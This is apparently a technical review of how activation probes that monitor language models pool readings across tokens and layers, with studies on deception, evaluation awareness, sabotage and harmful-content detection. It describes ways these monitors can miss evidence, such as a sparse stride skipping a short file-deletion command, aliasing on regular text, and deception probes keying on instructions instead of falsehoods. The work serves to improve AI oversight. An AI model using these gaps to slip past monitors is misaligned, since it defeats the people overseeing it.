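In the sycophancy data, the label depends on one word. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand studied a less extreme case in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), where the task was to detect whether single sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance issues. They trained linear probes on four models with 2,000 sentences per topic, and pooled the vectors before scoring. The best probe used the last token for environmental issues and the entry-by-entry maximum for social and governance issues.

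These wins are narrow. On environmental sentences, Qwen-3-8B reached 95.1% accuracy with the last token, 95.0% with the maximum and 94.2% with the mean, each plus or minus about one point. On two of the other three models, the maximum was 0.2 points ahead of the last token. The gap was larger on social issues, where Qwen-3-8B scored 92.2% with the maximum and 90.3% with the last token. The study provides weak evidence that different topics need different pooling rules, but better evidence that the choice of rule matters little for single sentences.

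The mean-pooled probe was less sensitive to prompt wording than the last-token probe. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the topic, and they tried seven prompts for governance. Across these, the last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, while the mean-pooled probe's varied by only 0.6 to 2.4. The final token comes from the prompt, so it makes sense that a change of wording affects it most.

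They also built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic. The mean-pooled score tracked that number closely, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. When they instead used whichever rule had been most accurate on single sentences for each model and topic, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.89. This is a good reason to average when measuring how much of a text concerns a topic, even where another rule is slightly better at detecting the topic.

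### Averaging over generated text

In the noise argument, the tokens are repeated measurements of the same thing. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) presents evidence that different tokens generated by a model also contain different parts of the relevant information.

They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its final-layer activations over the 128 tokens it wrote. They then tested whether captions of similar-looking images had similar activations, using an image model to measure how alike the images looked. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the pattern of similarities among the activations matches the pattern among the images, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

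| Pooling of the generated tokens | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Entry-by-entry maximum | 0.351 |
| Weights derived from attention | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

The mean beat the best of the 128 positions. Averages that mixed the first, middle and final thirds of the text also beat any one third, as one would expect if the thirds hold complementary information. To test whether noise reduction alone could explain the gain, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors. This lowered the alignment for matched pairs of captions and images, but not for shuffled pairs. Averaging therefore helps only if the tokens share some relevant content.

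Averaging over prompt tokens didn't bring the same gain. It gave an alignment of 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Activations at early prompt tokens can't reflect the rest of the caption, so including them may dilute the average, but the model writes every token of its reply after reading the whole caption.

Errors in the generated text can also make the average worse. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B descriptions written by OLMo3-7B, one of which placed a Dublin power station in Canada. As they averaged over more of OLMo3's text, the alignment first improved and then declined.

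This experiment used no labels or trained probe, so it supports averaging as a way to represent a text's content but is weaker evidence about detecting deception or danger. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) comes closer to that use because it tests probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. On data similar to the training data, the last response token worked about as well as the average over the response. On less similar data, the average was the most robust, and the last token was only about as robust as a random response token. Testing only on data similar to the training data can therefore hide the benefit of averaging.

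Most of these texts are fairly short. A later section covers how the mean fails on very long ones, and another covers attention probes on chains of thought.

### Does learned pooling overfit?

Attention pooling can in principle reproduce whichever simpler pooling rule suits the task, but it has more weights to train. A single-head attention probe has twice as many weights as a mean-pooled one, and an eight-head probe has 16 times as many. With few labelled texts, the extra weights can lead the probe to attend to words that predict the label only by chance.

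EleutherAI found that attention probes don't reliably match the simpler pooling rules they can reproduce. On two small Gemma models, mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes on one group of datasets, which included banking requests and news topics, but lost to them on another. On the first group, single-head attention probes had mixed results against mean-pooled probes, while eight-head probes mostly beat them. On the second group, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe that weights late positions heavily enough is a last-token probe.

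Part of the difficulty may come from the training method. EleutherAI's mean-pooled probes did better with LBFGS, an optimiser that works well on small convex problems, than with AdamW, which it used for the attention probes. Differences between pooling rules can therefore come partly from the choice of optimiser.

Unusual inputs can make learned pooling much worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the probes take each activation's distances from 600 reference points as input instead of the activation itself, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. Attention pooling was consistently worse than the mean on these inputs. Balancing the classes and penalising large weights more heavily both narrowed the gap, but neither closed it. Attention pooling came close to the mean on ordinary activations from a single model,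 so the problem seems to come from combining learned pooling with these inputs.

The best reply to the worry about overfitting comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who trained probes on datasets of different sizes. Taking the mean worked best on the smaller datasets, and attention and softmax pooling needed a minimum amount of data to reach the best average AUROC. Overfitting is therefore a concern when labels are scarce, but a few thousand texts were enough for learned pooling to slightly outperform the mean, even on data from other sources.

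Softmax pooling needed more data than the mean even though it has no more learned weights, so the number of weights can't fully explain these curves. Softmax pooling may need more data because the probe's own scores determine how much each token counts. While $w$ is still poor, the probe gives the most weight to the wrong tokens and then learns mainly from them. The mean avoids this problem because it weights every token equally.

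## The case for reading a random or evenly spaced subset of tokens

A researcher who pools over every token has to store or recompute every token's activation. For a 1,000-token text and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, these activations take up about 16 MB per layer. If neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, most of them add little. Keeping a tenth of the tokens lets the researcher fit ten times as many texts on the same disk. This matters mainly in training, since a monitor in live use doesn't need to store activations.

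### How much a subset keeps

Suppose a probe's scores on a text all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between two scores falls geometrically with distance. Neighbours have correlation $\rho$, tokens two apart $\rho^2$, and tokens $k$ apart $\rho^k$. The variance of the mean of $n$ scores is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho^{|i-j|}$$

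For a token far from both ends of the text, the inner sum is 1 for the token itself plus $\rho + \rho^2 + \dots$ on each side:

$$1 + \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The variance of the mean is therefore about $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$. The mean of $m$ independent scores would have variance $\sigma^2/m$, so the $n$ correlated scores are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

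independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 1,000 tokens and $\rho = 0.9$, it is about 53. At stride 10, 100 tokens remain, and the correlation between adjacent ones is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. They are worth about 48 independent scores, so discarding 90% of the activations loses only 8% of the effective sample.

This is an idealised example, and the result depends heavily on $\rho$. The table repeats the calculation for other strides and for $\rho = 0.5$. The last column gives the chance that a given five-token stretch contains no stored token.

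| Stride | Tokens kept | Storage, one layer | Effective size, ρ = 0.9 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Misses a five-token stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 MB | 53 | 333 | 0% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.3 MB | 51 | 188 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 MB | 48 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.8 MB | 39 | 50 | 75% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3 MB | 20 | 20 | 90% |

At $\rho = 0.5$, a stride of 10 loses 70% of the effective sample instead of 8%.

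### Measured correlations

In real models, the similarity between activations decays differently at different layers, rather than following a single geometric decay. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how this similarity changes with the distance between tokens in five models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the shallowest layers, it decayed within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it levelled off at a plateau that spanned the whole text. Subtracting each text's average activation removed the plateau, so the plateau reflects something that all the tokens of a text share.

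A more realistic model therefore adds a constant correlation $c$ to the part that decays:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \sigma^2\left[c + \frac{1-c}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right]$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, all 1,000 tokens are worth about 8.5 independent scores and every tenth token about 8.4.

This strengthens the case for storing fewer tokens from more texts. Under the same assumptions, a disk with room for 100,000 activations could hold 100 full texts or 1,000 texts at stride 10, equivalent to about 850 and 8,400 independent scores respectively. The comparison assumes that more labelled texts are available. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) gives another reason to prefer more texts. It compares probes trained on different numbers of synthetic conversations for three monitoring tasks, and concludes that the amount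 of data a probe needs depends on covering the kinds of conversation it will be used on. Storing more tokens from the same conversations doesn't improve that coverage.

Effective sample size only describes how well a subset estimates an average, and some information can last for far fewer tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo also measured how long sparse-autoencoder features stay active. For the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average run of activity rose from 1.1 tokens at the bottom of the model to 1.8 higher up, although some features stayed active for tens of tokens. If a label depends on a feature that is active for only one or two tokens, neighbouring tokens are a poor substitute for a skipped one.

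Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. That figure comes from the best combination of all 500 activations, so it doesn't measure how well the nearest stored token could stand in for a skipped one, and it isn't enough to justify skipping most tokens. They also found that correlations change with position in the text, and that later activations vary along more dimensions than earlier ones. So no single value of $\rho$ fits a whole text, and tokens from its opening don't represent the rest.

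These measurements concern whole activations or their features, but the formula uses the correlation between the probe's scores. A topic probe's scores may stay correlated for paragraphs, while a probe that detects a wrong number may score high at a single token. Before choosing a stride, a researcher can store the activations at every token of a few dozen texts, train a first probe, and measure how quickly the correlation between its scores falls with distance.

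### Missed events

The main cost of subsampling is that it can skip the evidence altogether. Suppose the only sign of danger in a 1,000-token text is a five-token command to delete some files. With a stride of 10 and a random starting point, five of the ten possible starts land on the command, so the probe misses it half the time. Drawing 100 of the 1,000 tokens at random misses it with probability

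$$\frac{900}{1000}\cdot\frac{899}{999}\cdot\frac{898}{998}\cdot\frac{897}{997}\cdot\frac{896}{996} \approx 0.59$$

Random draws do worse than even spacing because some fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. In a 1,000-token text, reading every tenth token can't miss a stretch of ten or more tokens, but 100 random draws miss a given 20-token stretch about 12% of the time.

The next table compares five ways to pick 100 tokens out of 1,000, again with $\rho = 0.9$ and no plateau. The event is five tokens long and lies near the middle of the text.

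| Sampling scheme | Effective size | Misses the event |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth token, random start | 48 | 50% |
| One random token from each run of ten | 46 | 52% |
| 100 random tokens | 36 | 59% |
| Ten random blocks of ten tokens | 12 | 86% |
| One random block of 100 tokens | 6 | 88% |

Contiguous blocks do badly on both measures because their tokens carry much of the same information and leave most of the text unread. They are still the right choice when the pooling rule needs neighbouring tokens. For example, McKenzie and colleagues tested 40-token rolling means, which can't be computed from every tenth token.

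Missing the relevant tokens does more harm at test time than in training. A probe trained on thousands of texts can still learn from the many where the evidence was kept, but if a monitor skips the one dangerous command in a conversation, no other text can make up for it. Misses also harm training when the label applies to the whole text, because the stored tokens are then labeled positive without containing the evidence.

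### Regular text

Even spacing has a weakness that random draws don't share. If every row of a table takes up ten tokens, a stride of 10 lands on the same column in every row. It might read all the dates and none of the amounts, or nothing except the separators. In signal processing this effect is known as aliasing. When a pattern repeats every $P$ tokens, a stride of $s$ reaches only

$$\frac{P}{\gcd(P, s)}$$

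of its $P$ positions, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. A stride of 10 reaches one position in a ten-token row, two in a four-token row and all seven in a seven-token row. Server logs, lists and repetitive code can have the same problem.

A random start doesn't solve this problem, because it only changes which column the probe reads. A prime stride such as 11 avoids most short patterns. Taking one random token from each run of ten breaks the alignment entirely, and in the table above the probe does only two points worse on each measure. Few real tables repeat exactly, because names and numbers differ in length, so the problem is probably worst for machine-generated text.

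### Sampling at boundaries

A researcher can also choose tokens based on the structure of the text. The probes in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) read the last token of each reasoning step and predict properties such as the arithmetic operation in that step. Like the final token of a text, the last token of a step can hold evidence from tokens that the probe never reads, if the model has carried it there. Reasoning also has other distinctive positions, such as pivot tokens, which a later section covers.

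*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) instead spaces its readings by percentage, taking them at the start and end of a model's reasoning and at several points between 5% and 75% of the way through. Every reasoning chain then supplies the same number of activations, whereas a fixed stride gives long texts more weight in training. But the gaps grow with the text, so an event of fixed length is easier to miss in a long chain.

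The largest reported difference between boundaries and random tokens comes from *Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026). The study fine-tunes a language model, rather than training a classifier, so that a simple predictor can forecast the model's later activations from its earlier ones.

Yuan inserted a marker between the steps of 6,132 solutions to competition maths problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them. An extra loss took activations at three positions and rewarded the model when the change from the first to the second pointed in the same direction as the change from the second to the third. Only the choice of positions differed between the versions with this loss. To test each model, Yuan predicted the activation at the next step boundary by extending the line through the previous two:

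$$\hat{z}_{k+1} = z_k + (z_k - z_{k-1})$$

The table gives the squared prediction error relative to the squared length of the true activation, on 3,400 maths solutions.

| Training | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 1× |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 1.6× |
| Extra loss at random tokens | 0.226 | 4× |
| Extra loss at random step boundaries | 0.010 | 96× |
| Extra loss at consecutive step boundaries | 0.006 | 168× |

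Moving the loss from random tokens to random boundaries cut the error by a factor of more than 20, and making the boundaries consecutive cut the remaining error by less than half. However, Yuan measured the error only at step boundaries, which favors the models trained there. Yuan's explanation is that random sampling spreads the training signal over all the tokens, while boundary sampling concentrates it on the few that the test uses.

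More predictable activations also didn't show whether the reasoning was correct. A score based on how sharply the path of activations bends detected faulty solutions with an AUROC of 0.509 in the original model and 0.564 after training at consecutive boundaries. The experiment supports training probes on the same kind of position they will read later, but it is weak evidence that boundaries are better for classification.

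### Drawing once or redrawing each epoch

Sampling tokens before storing the activations fixes the subset permanently. If it misses the five-token command, further training won't recover it. Drawing a new subset in each epoch, or pass through the training data, makes it unlikely that every subset misses the command. The chance that ten separate draws of 100 tokens all miss it is $0.59^{10}$, or about 0.5%.

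Redrawing gives up the saving in storage, though, because either every activation has to stay on disk or the model has to run again. It still saves memory and computation at each training step. A compromise that needs less storage or computation is to sample once but give each text its own random start, so that the dataset as a whole covers every offset.

When each token has its own loss, drawing a new random subset each time the probe trains on a text leads towards the same probe as reading every token. Individual training steps are noisier, but their average over many subsets equals the step for the full text. This isn't true when the loss applies to the maximum score. A random tenth of the tokens leaves out the highest-scoring one 90% of the time, so the probe mostly learns from tokens that wouldn't have determined the score of the full text.

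### What researchers do, and what they have tested

Random subsets are common in work on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which train on billions of tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains transcoders, networks that approximate a model's feed-forward layers using a small number of active features. It keeps only 512 random tokens from each sequence and mixes them in a buffer of 163,840 tokens, so each batch contains tokens from hundreds of sequences.

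*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, justifies mixing activations from different documents on the grounds that those from the same document are highly correlated, which can make the training data less diverse. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a buffer of a million tokens because shuffling the whole dataset would require storing all of its activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Gemma 2, suggests that a perfect shuffle probably wouldn't help much, but notes that this wasn't checked systematically.

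Some probe studies also subsample tokens. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses up to 128 tokens from each of 1,000 sequences. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, offer better evidence that a random subset can be enough. They gave six language models long strings of letters generated by processes with hidden states, and used linear probes to predict, at each letter, the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. They trained each probe on a random 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and the process. This shows that a fifth of the positions can be enough, but not how much training on the rest would have added.

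Few if any published studies train the same linear probe at several strides and compare the results, so the case for reading a subset of tokens rests mostly on the arithmetic above and on evidence from related methods. For example, *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-token scores before and after fine-tuning to find out what the model learned. In tests with 1 to 200 positions per text, about ten were enough for strong results.

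*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) tests stride directly, but on Whisper, a speech recognition model. Applying a stride of 2 twice removed 75% of the audio tokens and added few transcription errors on most benchmarks, though more on the harder ones. Neighbouring audio tokens come from overlapping stretches of sound, so they are redundant by design, unlike words. Redundancy also depends on what reads the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an activation reader, a tool covered in a later section, improves steeply as it receives more positions.

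### Keeping each text on one side of the split

Subsampling reduces the correlation between neighbouring readings but doesn't make tokens from the same text independent. If a text has tokens in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the text. For example, if the only training text about beekeeping has a positive label, the probe may learn that beekeeping is positive and so label that text's test tokens correctly. Training on even-numbered tokens and testing on odd-numbered ones is especially bad, because nearly every test token sits between two training tokens. Leaving a gap between training and test tokens isn't a reliable fix, because of the text-wide plateau that Cagnetta and Acevedo found in deep layers.

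It is safest to assign each text to one side of the train/test split before sampling any tokens, and to keep closely related texts on the same side. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

Ignoring such groups when splitting the data can inflate results. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests hallucination detectors on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. For one detector, a small neural network that reads Llama's activations, the AUROC was 0.904 when the questions were split at random and 0.765 when all the questions about a person stayed together. On Mistral, it fell from 0.867 to 0.681. A different detection method lost less than 0.03 on either model, so the inflation depends on how much a detector benefits from having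 the same people in the training and test data.

Leakage can also push a score below chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at layer 8 gave each test example the label of its training partner and was right only 24.4% of the time. Keeping the pairs together raised its accuracy to 56%. A layer sweep on the faulty split could have picked the wrong layer. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the same mistake produced accuracies of 84.5% for one probe and 21.75% for another.

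These mistakes also turn up in published work. *PRISM* (2026) audits the code for a probe that detects when a model recognises a test, and finds that 676 of the probe's 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training data. Such overlap is sometimes harmless, but a researcher has to run the grouped version to find out. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), grouping the data by question changed the accuracy by less than two percentage points.

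Confidence intervals also need to account for correlation between tokens from the same text, which can be done by resampling whole texts instead of single tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes on 1,000 texts and validates them on 200 others, so no text is split between the two sets. But it computes confidence intervals as if the roughly 21,000 validation tokens, about 105 per text, were independent, which gives a margin of about 0.005 on either side. If the probe's successes on two tokens from the same text had a correlation of 0.1, the validation tokens would provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, and the margin would be about 0.017.

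## One layer or many

A model computes an activation at every layer for each token, so a researcher must choose layers as well as tokens. A simple probe reads one layer, usually near the middle and chosen by a layer sweep. This keeps the probe small and leaves fewer activations to store. A probe can also read several layers or all of them, because a property may be spread across layers or may be strongest at different depths in different texts.

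The structure of the residual stream explains what extra layers can add. Write $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream at one token. The activation after layer $l$ is then

$$x^l = x^0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_l$$

A probe on layer $l$ applies the same weights to every one of these additions and can't read anything that higher layers add. A probe can instead read the activations of all $L$ layers concatenated, or joined end to end, with separate weights $w_l$ for each layer. Its score, leaving out the constant, is

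$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot x^l = v_1 \cdot x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} v_k \cdot u_k, \qquad v_k = w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_L$$

The vectors $v_k$ can take any values, so this probe can weight each layer's addition differently. Suppose layer 10 adds 1 to some entry when a request is harmful, and layer 20 subtracts it. A probe on layer 30 can't detect the signal, but a concatenated probe can. A probe on layer 15 would also work, but if the signal for another kind of harm appears only at layer 25, no single layer is enough. If signals stay in the residual stream once a layer has written them, the extra weights help little.

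### What changes with depth

In a model's early layers, an activation is still close to the embedding of its token, so the token's identity is easy to read. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes with depth in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to represent the meaning of texts. At each layer, they trained a linear map from a token's activation to the model's table of input embeddings, then tested whether it picked out the right token. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle. It partly recovered in later layers before falling again near the final ones.

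The usual account is that deeper layers encode less about word identity and more about abstract properties, until the last layers shift toward predicting the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) supports this account, reporting strong representations at mid-depth and a final layer that can be too specialised for the pretraining task. Rizwan and colleagues also tested sentence representations from each layer on tasks such as classification and retrieval, but their results fit the account less well. Performance rose through the early layers, dipped at about 40–60% of depth, and recovered towards the top, usually peaking in the last few layers but not always the very last. Clustering and reranking didn't show the dip.

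Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's representation was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Failures were most common at roughly the depths where word identity was hardest to read. A probe on a middle layer can therefore still depend on wording, even though a linear map recovers the exact words poorly there. The two studies disagree about the middle layers, but both are evidence against using the final layer by default.

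### Where single-layer probes peak

For some labels, a probe works at nearly any layer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained a logistic regression at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give a false answer, and the probes were applied to activations at the last token of the response. AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers and stayed above 0.996 at every layer after the first 30%, including the last.

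On a plateau like this, the identity of the best layer is close to arbitrary. Kumar estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and recording which layer came out on top:

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Best layer in the sweep | AUROC there | Typical peak when resampled | 95% interval for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.999 | 13 | 7–25 |
| 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.998 | 6 | 1–32 |
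| 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.999 | 31 | 18–47 |
| 27B | 62 | 27 | 1.000 | 26 | 9–61 |

For the 4B model, the best layer was the second from the top in the sweep but typically the sixth layer in the resampling. This is partly because the sweep excluded the first 30% of layers and the resampling did not. Kumar added this rule because early layers may reflect the instruction rather than deception, a confound discussed in a later section. For the 1B model, the best layer was the first one the rule allowed.

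The plateau may also arise partly because the label is easy to predict. In 29–41% of the responses labeled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes did about as well on these responses as on real falsehoods. The probes seem to have detected the instruction to deceive, which could be readable almost everywhere in the network.

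Other labels give different profiles across layers. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), probes for self-harm in short posts did best at 93–97% of the model's depth, in all four models and on both datasets. These probes used the same penalty on large weights at every layer, without rescaling the activations. This penalty has less effect where activations are larger, so differences in scale could have influenced which layer did best. By contrast, the preference probes of Gilg and colleagues did best near the middle of Gemma-3-27B.

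In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the best probes for four of the six training datasets were at layer 23 or 24 of 80, with AUROCs of 0.794 to 0.829. The paper cites a score of 0.642 at layer 71 as further evidence that later layers work less well. But layer 71 was the best of the 80 layers for the dataset that probe was trained on, so the low score may come from the dataset rather than the depth.

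These studies differ in model, label and token position as well as depth, so they don't establish a general rule for where to place a probe. The middle layers are a reasonable starting point for a sweep, but a sweep that stops there could miss a late peak like the one for self-harm.

### Evidence for reading several layers

The best-known evidence for using many layers is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It describes a linear probe trained on the concatenated activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations that contain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe.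 Probes with fewer layers consistently did worse.

This test is close to real use because it measures misses at a very low refusal rate. But it covers only one model and one area of harm, and the probe had a large training set.

Deception probes give a second reason to combine layers. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters and found that the best layer varied across models and tasks. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of probes on several layers, raised AUROC by 29% to 0.953 on a test about insider trading, and by 78% to 0.91 on one where a model under pressure conceals harmful knowledge. If these gains are relative, the single-layer probes scored about 0.74 and 0.51, and the second score is little better than guessing.

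Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction associated with deception rotates gradually from layer to layer. A weight vector fitted at one layer may therefore work poorly at another, and probes at different depths can make different mistakes.

An ensemble of linear probes that averages their scores is itself a linear probe on the concatenated activations, because the average of $w_l \cdot x^l + b_l$ over the layers is one large weighted sum. But an ensemble fits each layer's weights separately, while a probe trained on the concatenated activations fits them together and can use differences between layers. Joint training can recover a signal that one layer writes and another erases, but it is also more likely to fit accidental patterns. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, takes the ensemble approach. It fits a linear probe at each of six depths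 between 30% and 90%, after dividing each layer's activations by their typical size.

Probing more layers does not always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, linear probes on all layers did about as well as a probe on one layer 80% of the way through the model. When small neural networks were used instead of linear probes, the single layer did better on both datasets in one of the tasks. Extra layers may help less when one layer already holds most of the signal or when training data are limited.

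*ForeSight* (2026) predicts harmful output from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It reaches an F1 of 73.1, against 59.9 for what it calls the best single-layer probe. But the last layer alone scores 60.9, so the "best" layer can't have been the highest-scoring one in this comparison. ForeSight also selects individual entries within the activations, so the gain doesn't come only from using more layers.

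### Learning which layers count

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each layer, as an attention probe does for each token. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, learn both sets of weights. Their probe first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines those vectors across layers and passes the result to a linear classifier.

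In the smaller of their two learned designs, each stage scores its inputs with a weight vector $a$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$r_i = \tanh(a \cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad x_{\text{combined}} = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The first stage has a separate $a$ for each layer, and the second has a single $a$ shared by all the layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, this design has about 100,000 trained parameters. The larger design replaces the formula with multi-head self-attention, which lets tokens or layers exchange information before the probe pools them. It has about 35 million parameters.

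The table compares both designs with fixed pooling on Llama-3.2-3B. The first three columns give F1 in per cent and the last gives accuracy. ToxicChat contains real prompts to chatbots, WildGuardMix is a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and Emotion contains texts labelled with the emotion they express.

| Combination rule | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | Emotion |
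|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Learned weights | 80.5 | 64.8 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Both learned designs outperform the others in every column, and their lead is larger when the training prompts come from a different dataset. The table doesn't separate the benefit of choosing layers from that of choosing tokens, because each rule applies to both stages and every probe uses more than one layer.

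Meyoyan and Del Corro also examined the layer weights on ToxicChat. For toxic prompts that the probe classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, the top of the network. For non-toxic prompts, most of the weight was on the last two layers, with some on the embeddings. They conclude that the evidence is distributed across layers, with no single layer dominating.

The formula itself accounts for part of that result. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no layer can receive more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With 28 layers plus the embeddings, the most that one layer can receive is

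$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 28} \approx 0.21$$

Even if layer 20 held all of the evidence, at least 79% of the weight would go to other layers. The difference between toxic and non-toxic prompts is more informative, since the formula doesn't determine which layers get more weight.

### More weights need more labels

Concatenating layers multiplies the number of weights by the number of layers, which increases the risk of overfitting. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fits its probes on only 450 prompts. In one of its two models, a single layer's activation has 3,584 entries, and joining all 28 layers would give 100,352. The study also found that the penalty on large weights behaved erratically across layers unless the activations were rescaled first, which is another reason to put layers on a common scale before joining them.

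Using only the more informative entries can help. On Mistral-7B, *ForeSight* scored an F1 of 80.0 with all 131,072 entries (4,096 from each of 32 layers) and 86.7 after selecting the more informative ones.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labels the two approaches need. They compared a logistic regression that reads one layer at the last token with the probe of Cunningham and colleagues, which reads every layer at every token. The training sets ranged from 32 to a million labelled examples. The next table gives the number of labels each probe needed to bring its error halfway from the level of guessing to the lowest it could achieve. The task was to judge whether short factual statements are true.

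| Qwen2.5 model | Weights, one layer | Weights, all layers | Labels to half-way, one layer | Labels to half-way, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 1,788 | 8,177 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 99 | 2,132 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 63 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 15 | 243 |

Within each model, the all-layer probe needed about 5 to 22 times as many labels as the single-layer probe. But the all-layer probe on the 72B model needed about a thirtieth as many labels as the one on the 0.5B model, even though it has 30 times as many weights. Overfitting therefore depends on how clearly the model represents the property as well as on the number of weights.

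On the 32B model, the one-layer probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better with more. The two probes also read different tokens, so this crossover can't be attributed to layers alone. The threshold also doesn't hold for every task and model. Across tasks and models, switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 AUROC of it, 68% of the time, compared with 61% for always using the all-layer probe.

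### Compute and layer stride

Running a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition per entry. For $L$ layers of width $d$, that is about $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B and arrive at about 377,000 operations, using 46 layers and a width of 4,096. Those aren't that model's dimensions. Kumar lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives

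$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 = 666{,}624$$

The corrected figure is 77% higher, but their conclusion still holds. They compare the probe with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, 12,000 times as many as the probe.

Operation counts leave out the time it takes to collect and move the activations. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed Llama-3.2-3B on prompts, generating one token for each. On its own, the model took 26.4 milliseconds per prompt. Adding a probe raised this to 29.7 with fixed pooling over all layers and tokens, 30.9 with learned weights and 40.3 with self-attention. Running a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model first, instead of a probe, brought the total to 100.3 milliseconds. Their probes do more than a single weighted sum, but even the simplest one added 12%, which shows that reading every layer and token takes measurable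 time.

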